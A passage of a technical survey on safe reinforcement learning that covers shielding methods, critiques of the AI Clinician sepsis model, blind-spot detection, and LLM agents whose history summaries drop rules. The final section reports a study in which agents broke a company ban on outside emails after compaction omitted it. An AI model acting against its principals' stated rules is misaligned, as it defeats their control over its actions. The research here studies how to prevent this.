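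The prediction depends on how the robot behaved. If the robot later learns to turn away from the stairs every time, the same spot will count as safe in new episodes, though the stairs are still there. SRPL reduces this drift by training on data from many past policies. In the ablation, a distribution learned from the current policy alone helped less. A single probability of failure under the current policy didn't help CPO, probably because CPO's cost estimates already contained that information.

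The larger tasks included a robot hand that turns a pen without dropping it, a car in traffic, and the Safety Gym task PointGoal1. The table shows averages over five seeds.

| | Hand: return | Hand: drops in training | Car: success rate | Car: cost in training | PointGoal1: return | PointGoal1: cost per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 4,154 ± 1,798 | 6,667 ± 363 | 0.09 ± 0.10 | 2,715 ± 366 | 6.3 ± 3.3 | 1.61 ± 0.12 |
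| CPO with SRPL | 7,176 ± 1,392 | 4,797 ± 931 | 0.47 ± 0.34 | 1,997 ± 151 | 11.6 ± 2.3 | 1.49 ± 0.03 |
| Sauté RL | 3,831 ± 1,783 | 9,100 ± 2,557 | 0.08 ± 0.09 | 10,170 ± 1,196 | 3.6 ± 1.7 | 1.08 ± 0.02 |
| Sauté RL with SRPL | 4,094 ± 1,007 | 6,316 ± 1,634 | 0.15 ± 0.12 | 8,682 ± 814 | 4.5 ± 1.3 | 1.05 ± 0.01 |

With CPO, SRPL reduced drops by 28% and the car's cost by 26%. In PointGoal1, the cost fell by only 7%, but the return nearly doubled. SRPL improved return more when the inputs were harder. When the agent saw camera images instead of distance readings, SRPL raised CPO's return from 2.5 to 8.1. The paper reports a 30% fall in cost for this case, but the cost rate fell from 2.0 to 1.7, or 15%. The 30% figure matches the fall in the part of the rate above 1 per 100 steps.

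Sauté RL was the worst of the baselines at avoiding drops and collisions. The researchers suspect this is because its budget reading stays at 0 in these tasks until a violation occurs, so it gives no warning. Adding SRPL reduced its drops by 31%, which suggests that the two kinds of information complement each other. Even the best combination dropped the pen more than 4,600 times in training, so the method is suitable only where failures do little harm.

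A fixed horizon also misses dangers beyond it. The researchers give the example of a long one-way track that ends in an unsafe state. An agent that enters the track can no longer avoid that state, but the network rates the entrance as safe because the end is many steps away.

### Letting the agent distribute its risk

A model of the environment can identify such a track, because even the most careful policy will fail from the track's entrance. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) uses a model in this way and requires the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state to be at most p. For each state s, it computes an upper bound β(s) on the probability of failure under the most careful policy, so β is 1 on the one-way track.

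They then add a safety level q to the state, which is the probability of failure that the agent may still incur from there on. It starts at p. Along with each action, or random mixture of actions, the agent chooses a level for every state that might come next. The shield allows a choice only if it meets two conditions:

- The average of the next levels, weighted by the chances of reaching each state, is no higher than the current level.
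- No state receives a level below its β.

In the original two-state corridor, where somebody is in the robot's way half the time, the robot starts with a level of 0.05. It can assign 0 to the empty corridor u and 0.10 to the occupied corridor v, which average 0.05. It then always goes in u, and it can go 10% of the time in v because a collision has level 1 and waiting has level 0. This is the optimal safe policy, with a reward of 0.55, compared with 0.50 under an ordinary shield.

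Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every memoryless policy in the shielded environment is safe, including an untrained one. The average level can never rise, and an unsafe state always has level 1, so the agent can't reach unsafe states with a probability above its starting level. They also prove that the best policy inside the shield approaches the optimal safe policy as β approaches the true minimum risk. If β were 0.02 too high in both u and v, for example, the robot could assign at most 0.08 to v and would earn 0.54.

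### ProSh: a risk budget without a model

The probabilistic shield needs a finite environment with known chances of reaching unsafe states. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) removes this requirement. Its method, ProSh, learns a backup critic, which estimates the lowest expected cost still possible after each action. The state includes a risk budget x, now measured in expected cost, and the agent proposes a probability and a budget for each action.

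The shield first raises each proposed budget to at least the critic's estimate for that action. If the average budget t still fits within x, the proposal stands. Otherwise the shield mixes in the safest action. Ignoring discounting, it does so with probability

λ = (t − x)/(t − lowest estimated cost)

Suppose the robot is in v with a budget of 0.1 and proposes to go 60% of the time. Going costs 1 and waiting costs 0, so t is 0.6 and λ is 0.83. The shield replaces the robot's choice with waiting five times in six, so the robot goes 10% of the time.

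Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove an upper bound on ProSh's expected cost during training that depends only on the critic's accuracy. Their proof that ProSh preserves the optimal safe policy covers only deterministic environments. In a random environment such as the corridor, ProSh can lose that policy, because an agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities can't choose a separate budget for each possible next state. ProSh instead gives each next state its estimated minimum cost plus the same surplus. Both u and v therefore receive 0.05, which the robot has no use for in u and which lets it go only 5% of the time in v.

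| Method | Addition to the state | Limit applies to | Highest reward in the corridor | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauté RL | budget left after past costs | every episode | 0.50 | 0 |
| Probabilistic shield | allowed probability of failure from here on | probability of failure | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| ProSh | allowed expected cost from here on | expected cost | 0.525 | 0.025 |

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues present a similar small problem that Sauté RL can't solve, because the best policy risks a path whose cost exceeds the limit. This reflects a difference in standards rather than a defect, since an engineer who wants every round to stay within the limit should prefer the policy that earns 0.50.

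### The price of a larger state

If the parcel robot is allowed to bump somebody up to ten times, its budget has 11 possible values, and its 20.7 million states become about 228 million. A second budget of the same size would multiply this by 11 again. For a neural network, each budget is only one more input, but the agent must still learn how to act at every budget level. Sootla and colleagues note that, for this reason, a Lagrangian method may need less data. The probabilistic shield also enlarges the set of actions, since the agent must choose a level for every possible next state.

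An engineer can offset some of this growth by merging values of other state variables. With only two battery levels, the robot has 409,600 states, or 4.5 million with the budget included, still less than a quarter of the original number. Merging budget levels is riskier. If the robot treats budgets of 0 and 1 as the same, it again can't tell at the doorway whether it has enough budget left to push through. A conservative version would treat both as 0 and give up the delivery.

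The extra information can also be wrong. Sauté RL counts only recorded costs, so if a sensor misses one bump in five, a robot that uses up a budget of four bumps has bumped into people five times on average. In SRPL, a wrong estimate is one of many inputs, and the policy can learn to give it less weight, but nothing limits the harm if it doesn't.

Errors in the two shields affect the limit directly. If the probabilistic shield used probabilities estimated from the night logs, the robot could assign v a level of 1 and go every time, as it did with merged states. Ordinary value iteration can cause a similar error, because it approaches the minimum risk from below and understates it if it stops early. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use variants that guarantee an upper bound.

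ProSh learns its cost estimates, so they are least reliable at the start of training. If the critic estimates the cost of going in v at 0.2 instead of 1, a budget of 0.1 lets the robot go half the time, for an expected cost of 0.5, five times the budget. If no collisions have occurred yet and the critic estimates the cost at 0, the shield may not intervene at all.

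## The AI Clinician: 750 patient groups in sepsis treatment

Most of the experiments so far took place in simulations, where a mistake harms nobody. The AI Clinician applies state aggregation to the records of real patients. It recommends doses of two treatments for sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors in intensive care usually give fluids through a drip and, if that isn't enough, add vasopressors, which raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Too little treatment can leave the organs short of blood, but too much can also damage them. *Artificial intelligence in health care* gives a hospital mortality of over 40% for septic shock, the most severe form, and notes that the right balance between the two treatments is still in dispute.

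### From hospital records to recommended doses

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, developed the system from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records from a Boston teaching hospital. They built it in six steps:

1. They selected 17,083 admissions of adults with sepsis and extracted 48 variables, including age, long-term illness, vital signs, laboratory results and treatments received.
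2. They divided up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis into four-hour windows. Within each window, they averaged readings such as heart rate and added up quantities such as urine output.
3. They used an algorithm called k-means to sort the windows into 750 groups with similar measurements. Each group became a state, and death and discharge became two more.
4. They recorded the total fluid and the highest vasopressor dose in each window, using five levels for each. This gave 25 possible actions.
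5. They set a final reward of 100 for a patient who was alive after 90 days and −100 for one who had died, with no reward before that.
6. They counted how often each action led from one state to another, left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, and calculated the policy with the highest expected reward.

Komorowski and colleagues wanted detailed groups but avoided using more than 1,000 states, because many would then have contained very little data. They trained the system on 13,666 patients with about 14 windows each. Each state therefore contains about 260 windows on average, or ten per action, with far fewer for doses that doctors rarely give.

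The researchers then estimated how well the policy would have done on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units. Its median estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' actual treatment. The policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressors than the doctors gave. Patients would have received vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

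### What similar measurements can hide

K-means starts with 750 centres and assigns each window to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its windows, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Komorowski and colleagues rescaled the variables beforehand to make them comparable. Two patients who differ by three standard deviations in one variable and are otherwise identical have a squared distance of 9, while two who differ by half a standard deviation in all 48 variables have a squared distance of 12. K-means is therefore more likely to group the first pair together, even if their one difference determines whether a dose is dangerous. The grouping ignores what happens to patients after each dose, so it would pass AlwaysSafe's test for cost or any of the tests for preserving reward only by chance.

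Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, point out that a doctor needs to know about a patient's heart condition and the events of the last 24 hours to choose a vasopressor dose well. About 30% of the MIMIC-III patients in the AI Clinician study had congestive heart failure, which can make extra fluid dangerous. The 48 variables include a measure of long-term illness, but the other variables can easily outweigh it. A group could therefore contain patients with and without heart failure, and the policy would recommend the same amount of fluid for all of them.

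Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, describe how averaging can merge different patient states before the clustering begins. Doctors usually aim for an average arterial pressure of at least 65 mm Hg. Suppose a patient's pressure is 75 for three hours and 45 for one, until a doctor gives a vasopressor. The four-hour average is 67.5, the same as for a patient whose pressure stayed at 67.5. The record then shows a vasopressor given at normal pressure, and the system could learn to recommend the drug to patients who don't need it. Jeter and colleagues present this as a possibility and don't show that the AI Clinician learned it.

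They also object that a state describes only the present four-hour window. A blood pressure of 70 may be falling from 90 or recovering from 50, and a doctor would treat these patients differently. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues concede in their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), that four hours is "quite coarse". They call it an initial compromise between the available data and the ability to model sudden changes, and say later versions might use shorter intervals.

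Merging can also make a helpful drug look harmful. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, warn that this can happen when an analysis ignores how sick patients are, because the sickest get the most treatment and still die more often. The following numbers are invented, with equally many mild and severe cases:

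| | Share who get the drug | Survive with the drug | Survive without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 10% | 95% | 90% |
| Severe cases | 90% | 60% | 50% |
| Merged | 50% | 63.5% | 86% |

The drug helps both kinds of patient, but the merged figures make withholding it look better. Doctors chose who got the drug, so the treated patients are mostly severe cases and the untreated ones mostly mild. The merged state therefore weights the two kinds of patient differently for each action, whereas in the corridor example the weights were the same for every action. More records of the same kind would make the figures more precise but would not correct this error.

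Jeter and colleagues asked for evidence that the 750-state model fits the data. Komorowski and colleagues replied with a simulation of 2.5 million patients treated as the doctors had treated real ones. The simulated mortality was 22.47%, against 22.5% in the data, and records averaged 14.51 steps, against 14.42. A model with a single state for all patients would match both averages equally well if it gave every patient a 1.56% chance of dying and a 5.37% chance of discharge at each step. The test therefore can't detect a bad merge, and it doesn't show what would happen under a different policy.

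### Objections to the reward, the data and the evaluation

Jeter and colleagues think a reward based only on survival prevents the system from learning how the drugs affect blood pressure. They would add short-term rewards, such as one for keeping the pressure normal. Komorowski and colleagues reply that survival is what matters to patients, and that treatments which improve short-term readings sometimes reduce long-term survival. The 2019 guidelines, which Komorowski co-wrote, similarly warn that rewarding only blood pressure could lead to harmful overuse of vasopressors.

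A CMDP could address both concerns by keeping survival as the reward and counting hours of dangerously low blood pressure as a cost. But its state would have to include those hours, and a four-hour average can hide them.

The dispute over the data is partly about whether to trust the doctors' decisions. Jeter and colleagues argue that nearly two-thirds of the patients never received vasopressors and so did not need the system's advice. Komorowski and colleagues reply that this assumes the doctors were right to withhold the drugs, and that whether to start a drug is one of the hardest decisions doctors make. They also defend excluding hospitals with incomplete records, which Jeter and colleagues had criticised.

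Jeter and colleagues built their own version of the system from 5,366 patients who received both treatments. For one patient, it recommended no treatment during several hours of low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues object that this model differs from theirs and that the example is a single, possibly unusual patient. Jeter's version also used one-hour windows, so four-hour averaging can't explain its failure.

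The objections to the evaluation are stronger. Nobody had treated patients according to the new policy, so Komorowski and colleagues estimated its value by importance sampling. This method gives more weight to recorded patients whose treatment resembles what the policy would have chosen. A patient's weight is a product of one ratio per window:

(probability of the dose under the new policy) / (probability of the dose under the doctors' policy)

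For this calculation, the AI Clinician gives its recommended dose 99% of the time and divides the remaining 1% among the other 24 doses. If doctors give the recommended dose and another dose equally often, the ratio for the recommended dose is about 2,400 times as large. The few patients whose whole treatment matched the recommendations can then dominate the estimate.

Gottesman and colleagues measured this effect in 2018 on a similar 750-state policy that always gave its recommended dose. On average, only 25 of 3,855 test patients had nonzero weight. These patients stayed for an average of 3.7 windows, compared with 13 for all patients. With one estimator, never treating anyone appeared to be the best policy, because the calculation included only patients who had needed neither treatment.

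Jeter and colleagues found that giving no drugs also scored better than the doctors in most versions of the AI Clinician model. Komorowski and colleagues agree that importance sampling overestimates the no-drug policy. They argue that the same bias can't explain their own policy's score, because the policy recommends more vasopressors than the doctors gave. This answers the objection that the policy scores well by withholding treatment, but the patients whose treatment matched its recommendations could still be unusual in other ways.

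The main estimate, a value of 84.5, is also implausibly high. With rewards of 100 for survival and −100 for death, it implies a mortality of about 8% without discounting and less with it. Actual hospital mortality in these units was 16.4%, so better dosing of two treatments would have had to prevent more than half of all deaths.

The finding that mortality was lowest near the recommended doses is no more reliable. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same kind of graph for a random policy and for one that gave no treatment, and mortality was again lowest where actual and recommended doses agreed. Sicker patients get larger doses, which are further from what most policies recommend. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge a further flaw in their graph, which averages each patient's differences from the recommended dose, so someone who received a litre too much and later a litre too little counts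 as a perfect match.

They call the AI Clinician a proof of concept that is "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device, and say it may have learned to make some wrong decisions.

### Counting hazardous decisions

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, studied the safety of the AI Clinician. The team included three of the system's original developers. They used expert opinion and earlier research to define four hazardous decisions, then counted how often doctors had made them at 984,269 decision points in MIMIC-III. Two of the definitions use central venous pressure, a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation.

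| Hazardous decision | Decision points at risk | Doctors' hazardous choices |
|---|---|---|
| A: no vasopressor and little or no fluid when blood pressure is below 55 | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| B: maximum vasopressor when blood pressure is above 95 | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C: no fluid when blood pressure is at most 55 and central venous pressure at most 5 | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| D: maximum fluid when blood pressure is at least 75, central venous pressure at least 15 and over 10 litres have accumulated | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

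In total, Festor and colleagues count 21,489 hazardous choices by doctors and 20,079 by the original AI Clinician, about 7% fewer. (The four scenarios in the table add up to 22,489, perhaps because of overlap or a misprint.) The system made significantly fewer hazardous choices than the doctors in scenarios A, B and D, but the difference in C was not significant.

They then trained a new version with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision. The new version made 18,929 hazardous decisions, 12% fewer than the doctors and 6% fewer than the original system. It also recommended low doses of vasopressors more often, possibly to treat low blood pressure that the earlier policy had left untreated.

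The reduction is modest, given that the penalty targets these decisions. Festor and colleagues chose the 30-point penalty by trial and error. If survival and death are still worth 100 and −100, the policy would still select a hazardous action whenever its estimated survival benefit over the alternatives exceeded 15 percentage points. If the new policy still chooses treatments by patient group, merging could also dilute the penalty, as it did in the corridor example. In a group where a tenth of the windows have a blood pressure below 55, the average penalty for giving no treatment would be 3 points.

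A shield could avoid this problem by checking the actual measurements before making a recommendation. All four hazards depend on recorded numbers, so it could in principle block all 18,929 choices. But some of these choices may be correct. Festor and colleagues note that doctors may deliberately keep blood pressure high after certain brain haemorrhages, and that the data probably include dying patients whom doctors chose not to treat for low pressure. In scenario A, doctors made hazardous choices more often for less sick patients, which suggests that they sometimes tolerated low pressure on purpose. Warning the doctor would therefore be safer than blocking the recommendation automatically.

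Festor and colleagues didn't measure whether the hazardous choices led to worse outcomes. They estimated the new policy's value at 90, the original's at 99.5 and the doctors' at 0, and concluded that the safety constraints did not substantially impair performance. These estimates are hard to take literally. On the original reward scale, 99.5 would mean almost no deaths and 0 would mean that half the doctors' patients died, but 90-day mortality in the 2018 study was 18.9%. The counts of hazardous choices are better evidence because they don't depend on estimated survival.

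### Do different groups lead to different doses?

In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues stress the need to understand how sensitive treatment policies are to the choices made in developing them, because following an untested policy could endanger patients. In 2018, Gottesman and colleagues tested sensitivity to one of those choices, the grouping of patients' measurements. They sorted sepsis patients' measurements into 100 groups with k-means, learned a treatment policy, and repeated this four times with different random starting points for the clustering. The new policies agreed with the original on only 26 ± 5% of treatment choices. With 200 groups, agreement with the original fell to 14 ± 2%.

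Two policies that chose uniformly at random among 25 actions would agree 4% of the time, so these policies agreed more often than chance. Some of the disagreements may have been small. In the AI Clinician, for example, 40 and 60 millilitres of fluid over four hours count as different actions. In other cases, two doses may have had almost the same estimated value. The experiment shows that an arbitrary detail of the grouping can change most recommendations, but it doesn't show how many of those changes would matter to a patient.

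Komorowski and colleagues chose the final AI Clinician from 500 models, each built from a different clustering. They kept the model whose policy had the highest lower confidence bound on its estimated value. If its groupings are as unstable as those of Gottesman and colleagues, the choice of model determined many of the recommended doses. Komorowski and colleagues based that choice on an uncertain survival estimate, without checking whether the model's groups separated patients with different risks.

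They also kept one policy fixed and modelled the doctors' behaviour with 500 different clusterings. The policy's lower confidence bound exceeded the doctors' upper bound in 66.4% of them. In the other third, changing only the groups used for the evaluation removed this clear advantage.

*Prediction-guided clustering for sepsis phenotyping* provides some evidence that different groups need different doses. It estimated the value of treatments for several groups of patients in an Amsterdam database. In two groups, a wide range of doses appeared to work well, while in two others the range was much narrower. A policy that merged a group from each pair could choose a dose that suits only the patients with the wider range. The estimates are based on doctors' past decisions, so differences in how sick the patients were could also distort them.

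Researchers still group patients by similar measurements. For its sepsis experiments, *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) tried several numbers of k-means groups and kept the solution with the lowest clustering loss. This loss measures how far patients are from the centre of their group and does not consider their response to treatment. It also tends to fall as the number of groups rises, so choosing the lowest loss favours the largest number tried.

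Other recent work replaces the groups with learned representations. Gao (2025), in *Stable CDE Autoencoders with Acuity Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained an encoder on irregular intensive-care measurements and encouraged its output to correlate with standard scores of how sick a patient is. The resulting policy had an estimated return above 0.9 when training was stable and about 0 when it was unstable. The estimate, which again comes from importance sampling, evidently depends heavily on the state definition. Khakharova, Sakizloglou and Lambers (2025), in *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, tested two encoders that represent patient data as a graph. They consider the approach promising but emphasise that learning good representations for sepsis is complex.

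*The Mechanism Matters* (2026) found almost no effect from adding medical knowledge. It added information from a network of 59 clinical concepts and their relations to either the state or the reward. The estimated value was 8.83 ± 0.29 without the network, 8.79 ± 0.27 with it in the state and 8.87 ± 0.28 with it in the reward. The paper suggests that the network may have covered too little of the patient data (about 60%) or that the coarse version of the treatment problem may have hidden any benefit.

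Policies with similar values can recommend different doses. Two policies could have the same average survival even if one gives too much fluid to patients with heart failure and the other gives too little to patients without it. A more informative experiment would change only the state definition and keep the patients, reward and learning algorithm the same. It would then measure how many patients' doses change, by how much, and how many of the new doses are hazardous under a definition such as those of Festor and colleagues.

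## Blind spots: when the training state lacks a feature that matters for safety

Grouping patients into states can hide a heart condition that the hospital had recorded. A simulator may also lack, from the start, a feature that matters for safety, because its engineer didn't think of it. The agent then can't distinguish real situations that differ only in that feature. AlwaysSafe's procedure can't prevent this, because it depends on the engineer knowing which variables affect safety.

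*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car trained in a simulator without emergency vehicles. On a real road, the car perceives an ambulance as just another large vehicle and keeps driving when it should pull over. The paper presents a method for finding such errors with an expert's help, and the journal version, *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2020), extends it.

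### What counts as a blind spot

Let O(s) be what the agent observes in the real state s, and let π_sim be the policy it learned in the simulator. A function A(s, a) is 1 if action a is unacceptable in s, and 0 otherwise. An observation o is a blind spot if

there is a real state s with O(s) = o and A(s, π_sim(o)) = 1

Suppose the parcel robot trained in a simulated building without people and learned to go through the narrow corridor every time. The corridor is a blind spot because going through is unacceptable when somebody is standing there. It counts as a blind spot however rarely that happens. As with a shield on a grid, one dangerous state determines how all the states that look the same are treated.

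The definition doesn't specify what makes an action unacceptable. In the experiments, Ramakrishnan and colleagues calculated the value of each action from the reward in the real task, and counted an action as unacceptable if its value was too far below that of the best action. This detects danger only if danger reduces reward. In the corridor, danger doesn't reduce reward, so A would have to account for the separate cost.

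### Why more training doesn't remove the error

In the simulator the corridor is always empty, so more practice there only teaches the robot to go. Training in the real building would reveal the collisions, but the robot would still have to act the same way whether the corridor was empty or occupied, and would lose as much reward as it did after the merge in the two-state example. A better learning algorithm can't recover that reward, but a robot with a memory might recover some of it after seeing somebody enter the corridor a moment earlier.

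Making the agent more careful when it is uncertain doesn't reliably help either. The robot has been through the simulated corridor thousands of times, so it has little reason to be uncertain there. Ramakrishnan and colleagues note that an agent with a limited representation can have misleading uncertainty estimates, and that blind spots occur where it is confident but wrong.

### Learning from corrections and demonstrations

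The method needs an expert who can perceive the missing feature, such as a person or a machine with better sensors. One option is for the expert to watch the agent act in the real environment and correct it whenever it is about to do something unacceptable. The agent's observation at each step then gets the label "acceptable" or "unacceptable".

Alternatively, the expert demonstrates the task while the agent compares each of the expert's actions with its own choice. Demonstrations are usually easier to obtain because nobody has to monitor the agent. But a mismatch is weaker evidence of a blind spot than a correction is, since both actions may be acceptable. For example, a robot can pass a pillar on either side.

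Even an expert who never makes a mistake can give conflicting labels for one observation. The expert can tell an empty corridor from an occupied one, but the robot records the labels for both under "corridor". One unacceptable label from a correction proves that the corridor is a blind spot, but acceptable labels alone can never rule this out. If somebody is there on 5% of visits, the robot has a 36% chance of collecting 20 acceptable labels in a row. The chance of an unbroken run of acceptable labels doesn't fall below 5% until the 59th visit.

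To combine the labels, Ramakrishnan and colleagues use the Dawid–Skene algorithm, a method from 1979:

1. It averages the labels for each observation to get a first guess at whether the observation is a blind spot.
2. From these guesses, it estimates how common blind spots are, and how often blind spots and safe observations receive each label.
3. It uses these estimates to recalculate the probability that each observation is a blind spot.
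4. It repeats the second and third steps until the results settle.

Suppose the method estimates that 10% of observations are blind spots, and that mismatches occur 40% of the time in blind spots and 5% of the time elsewhere. An observation with three mismatches in ten demonstrations then has a 70% chance of being a blind spot, although a majority vote would label it safe. For corrections, Ramakrishnan and colleagues set the probability that a safe observation receives an unacceptable label to zero.

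A random forest then learns to predict blind spots among observations that the expert never labelled. This works only if blind spots are related to something the agent can observe, as ambulances are to vehicle size. Blind spots are often rare, so the method repeats their examples in the training data until they are as common as the other examples. It then sets a threshold so that the forest flags about as many blind spots as estimated from the labels. In use, the agent follows its simulator policy but asks the expert what to do whenever the forest flags a blind spot.

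### Results in two games

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method on modified versions of two games, with a second version of each game standing in for the real world. In Catcher, the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. The "real" game also drops bad fruit on the right-hand side, and the agent receives a penalty of 100 for being directly underneath it, but can't tell bad fruit from good. In Flappy Bird, the agent steers a bird between pipes and learns to fly high as it approaches them. The "real" game includes some copper pipes, and the agent receives a penalty of 100 for flying high near these, but can't see what a pipe is made of.

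The expert was a program with access to the complete state. A strict version accepted only the best action, while a lenient version rejected only more serious mistakes. The baselines were taking a majority vote of the labels and passing every label to the classifier unchanged. When the labels came from randomly chosen states in Catcher, the Dawid–Skene algorithm did much better than both baselines. With demonstrations and a lenient expert, it did no better than the majority vote.

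The source of the labels mattered more than how the method combined them. The F1 score combines the share of blind spots a classifier finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. For unlabelled observations in Catcher under a lenient expert, the score was 0.70 with direct labels on randomly chosen states, 0.52 with corrections and 0.27 with demonstrations. Random states give a fairer sample of the dangers, but a person wouldn't naturally give feedback that way.

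The Flappy Bird results show what these predictions were worth in play:

| | Reward, strict expert | Asked for help | Reward, lenient expert | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 12.7 | 100% | 12.7 | 100% |
| Never asks | −318.8 | 0% | −316.2 | 0% |
| Learned from corrections | −147.2 | 21% | −125.4 | 14% |
| Learned from demonstrations | −197.8 | 20% | −186.5 | 23% |
| Demonstrations with reviewed mismatches | −151.2 | 25% | −373.5 | 5% |

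With corrections from the lenient expert, the agent asked for help 14% of the time and closed 58% of the gap between never asking and always asking. It was still far from safe. If the rewards are totals per game, a reward of −125 means the bird incurred the penalty of 100 more than once per game on average.

The last row shows that more accurate labels can make an agent less safe. The expert reviewed each mismatch and said whether the agent's action would have been acceptable. Early in the approach to a copper pipe, flying high was still acceptable, so the agent stopped asking for help there. It then flew high into the danger zone, where the expert had never been and the agent had no labels.

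Corrections leave a similar gap, because the expert intervenes before the agent reaches the worst states. Ramakrishnan and colleagues reduced this gap in the journal version. They used the recorded moves to estimate where the agent would have gone next, and extended each unacceptable label a few steps along that path. This increased the reward in both games without the agent having to enter the dangerous states.

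### How far the labels can be trusted

More accurate predictions of blind spots don't guarantee better behaviour. In one comparison in Catcher, the expert either always demonstrated the best action or chose at random among acceptable ones. Choosing at random raised the accuracy of the combined labels from 48% to 93%, but the agent's reward fell from 44.9 to −9.7. The algorithm now underestimated how common blind spots were, so the alarm threshold was too high and the agent asked for help 15% of the time instead of 29%. With the less accurate labels, the agent had done better because it mistook many safe states for blind spots and so asked for help more often.

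That comparison used 50,000 labels. A person giving one label per second would need almost 14 hours, even though the game's state consists of only three numbers. People also react late, so a correction may arrive after the action it refers to. Ramakrishnan and colleagues leave tests with human experts to future work.

A human expert may also overlook the danger. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*, model the blind spots of both the person and the agent to decide which of them should be in control. Their method first uses demonstrations to find features that the person relies on and the agent lacks. It then uses mismatches between the person and the agent to learn where the agent's blind spots are. This could help an engineer identify a missing feature if the person's actions depend on it. If nobody looks into the corridor before sending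 the robot through, the demonstrations will not show that the presence of people matters.

### Adding the feature, asking for help or acting cautiously

Adding the missing feature is the only complete solution. If the parcel robot gets a sensor that detects people, and trains with people in the corridor, it can follow the optimal safe policy of the two-state example and earn 0.55 per round. But the engineer has to know which feature is missing, and the simulator must also represent how people behave.

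Asking for help requires less knowledge, since the robot only needs to recognise that something might be wrong. In the two-state corridor, both situations look identical, so the robot would have to ask every round. If the expert sends it through when the corridor is empty and tells it to wait otherwise, the robot earns 0.50 and never hits anyone. A feature related to the presence of people, such as whether the lights are on, could let it ask less often. But if the classifier misses the blind spot, the robot goes every time, as it did before.

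The third option is to act cautiously whenever the robot is in the corridor. This needs no expert once the corridor is known to be dangerous, but it earns only 0.10, even when the robot has an estimate of how often people are there. Without that estimate, the robot has to wait every time and earns nothing. Asking is therefore better than caution as long as the penalty for each question is less than the value of 0.4 deliveries. For a car that needs an answer within a second, asking may be impossible, and slowing down near every large vehicle may be the safest choice until the engineer can add the feature.

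### Language-model agents that summarise their own history

A feature can also go missing while an agent is working. The history of an agent built on a large language model consists of the user's instructions, the agent's own actions, such as using an email program, and the results. The model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so many systems replace a long history with a short summary, a step known as compaction. If the summary leaves out a rule, the agent may act as though nobody had stated it.

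Summarising an agent's history is analogous to state aggregation. Two histories that differ only in whether the user forbade an action may lead to the same summary, and the agent then has to treat them alike. But unlike a fixed map φ, a language model may summarise the same history differently each time.

*Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that acts on a learned abstract state from the first step and updates that state with a fixed program. *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (2025) analyses the facts an agent extracts as a form of approximate bisimulation. Such an abstraction can drop a rule unnoticed if breaking the rule changes neither the reward nor what happens next, as with the bisimulation metrics for images.

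Researchers also use reinforcement learning to train agents to work from summaries. *ReSum* (2025) describes a search agent that periodically summarises its work and restarts from the summary. In *CompactionRL* (2026), the agent writes a summary during training and continues from that summary and its most recent turns. If the reward measures only whether the agent completes its task, this training does not reward the agent for keeping a rule in its summary that makes the task harder.

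*RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) uses a different standard, under which a summary should lead to the same behaviour as the full history, and adds a penalty when the behaviour differs. With a small model, this scored 4.6 percentage points higher than training on task reward alone on a web-research benchmark, and 4.3 points higher on a programming benchmark. Those results measure task performance. The same penalty could in principle protect safety rules, but only if the training tasks include situations where the rule changes what the agent does. Otherwise, a summary that omits the rule leads to the same behaviour and incurs no penalty.

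### How often rules survive a summary

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured what happens when a summary of an agent's history may omit a rule. In one of nine tasks, a company forbids emails to outside addresses. The agent works for a while, the system summarises its history, and a user then asks the agent to email an outside lawyer. Chen ran every task three times with each of seven models.

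| What the agent could see | Requests on which it broke the rule |
|---|---|
| Full history, including the rule | 0% |
| Summary of that history | 30% |
| No rule at any point | 47% |
| Summary with the rule added back word for word | 0% |

After summarising, the rate of rule-breaking ranged from 0% to 59% across models. In a separate check of 81 summarised histories, the agent never broke the rule in the 18 that kept it, but did in 40% of the 63 that lost it. Length alone doesn't explain the failures, since one model, GLM-5.1, never broke the rule when it was visible in a long unsummarised history. The same model broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted it, and never when Chen put it back.

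Which model wrote the summary mattered more than which model acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of cases with its own summaries and in 53% with summaries by another model, DeepSeek. Summarising raised violations of company-specific rules by 50 percentage points. It raised violations of general safety norms by only 6, probably because models have learned to refuse requests such as disclosing a customer's social security number even without being told to. Chen set tight word limits for the summaries. Violations fell from 28% to 7% when the limit rose from 15 to 300 words, so systems that allow longer summaries may lose fewer rules.

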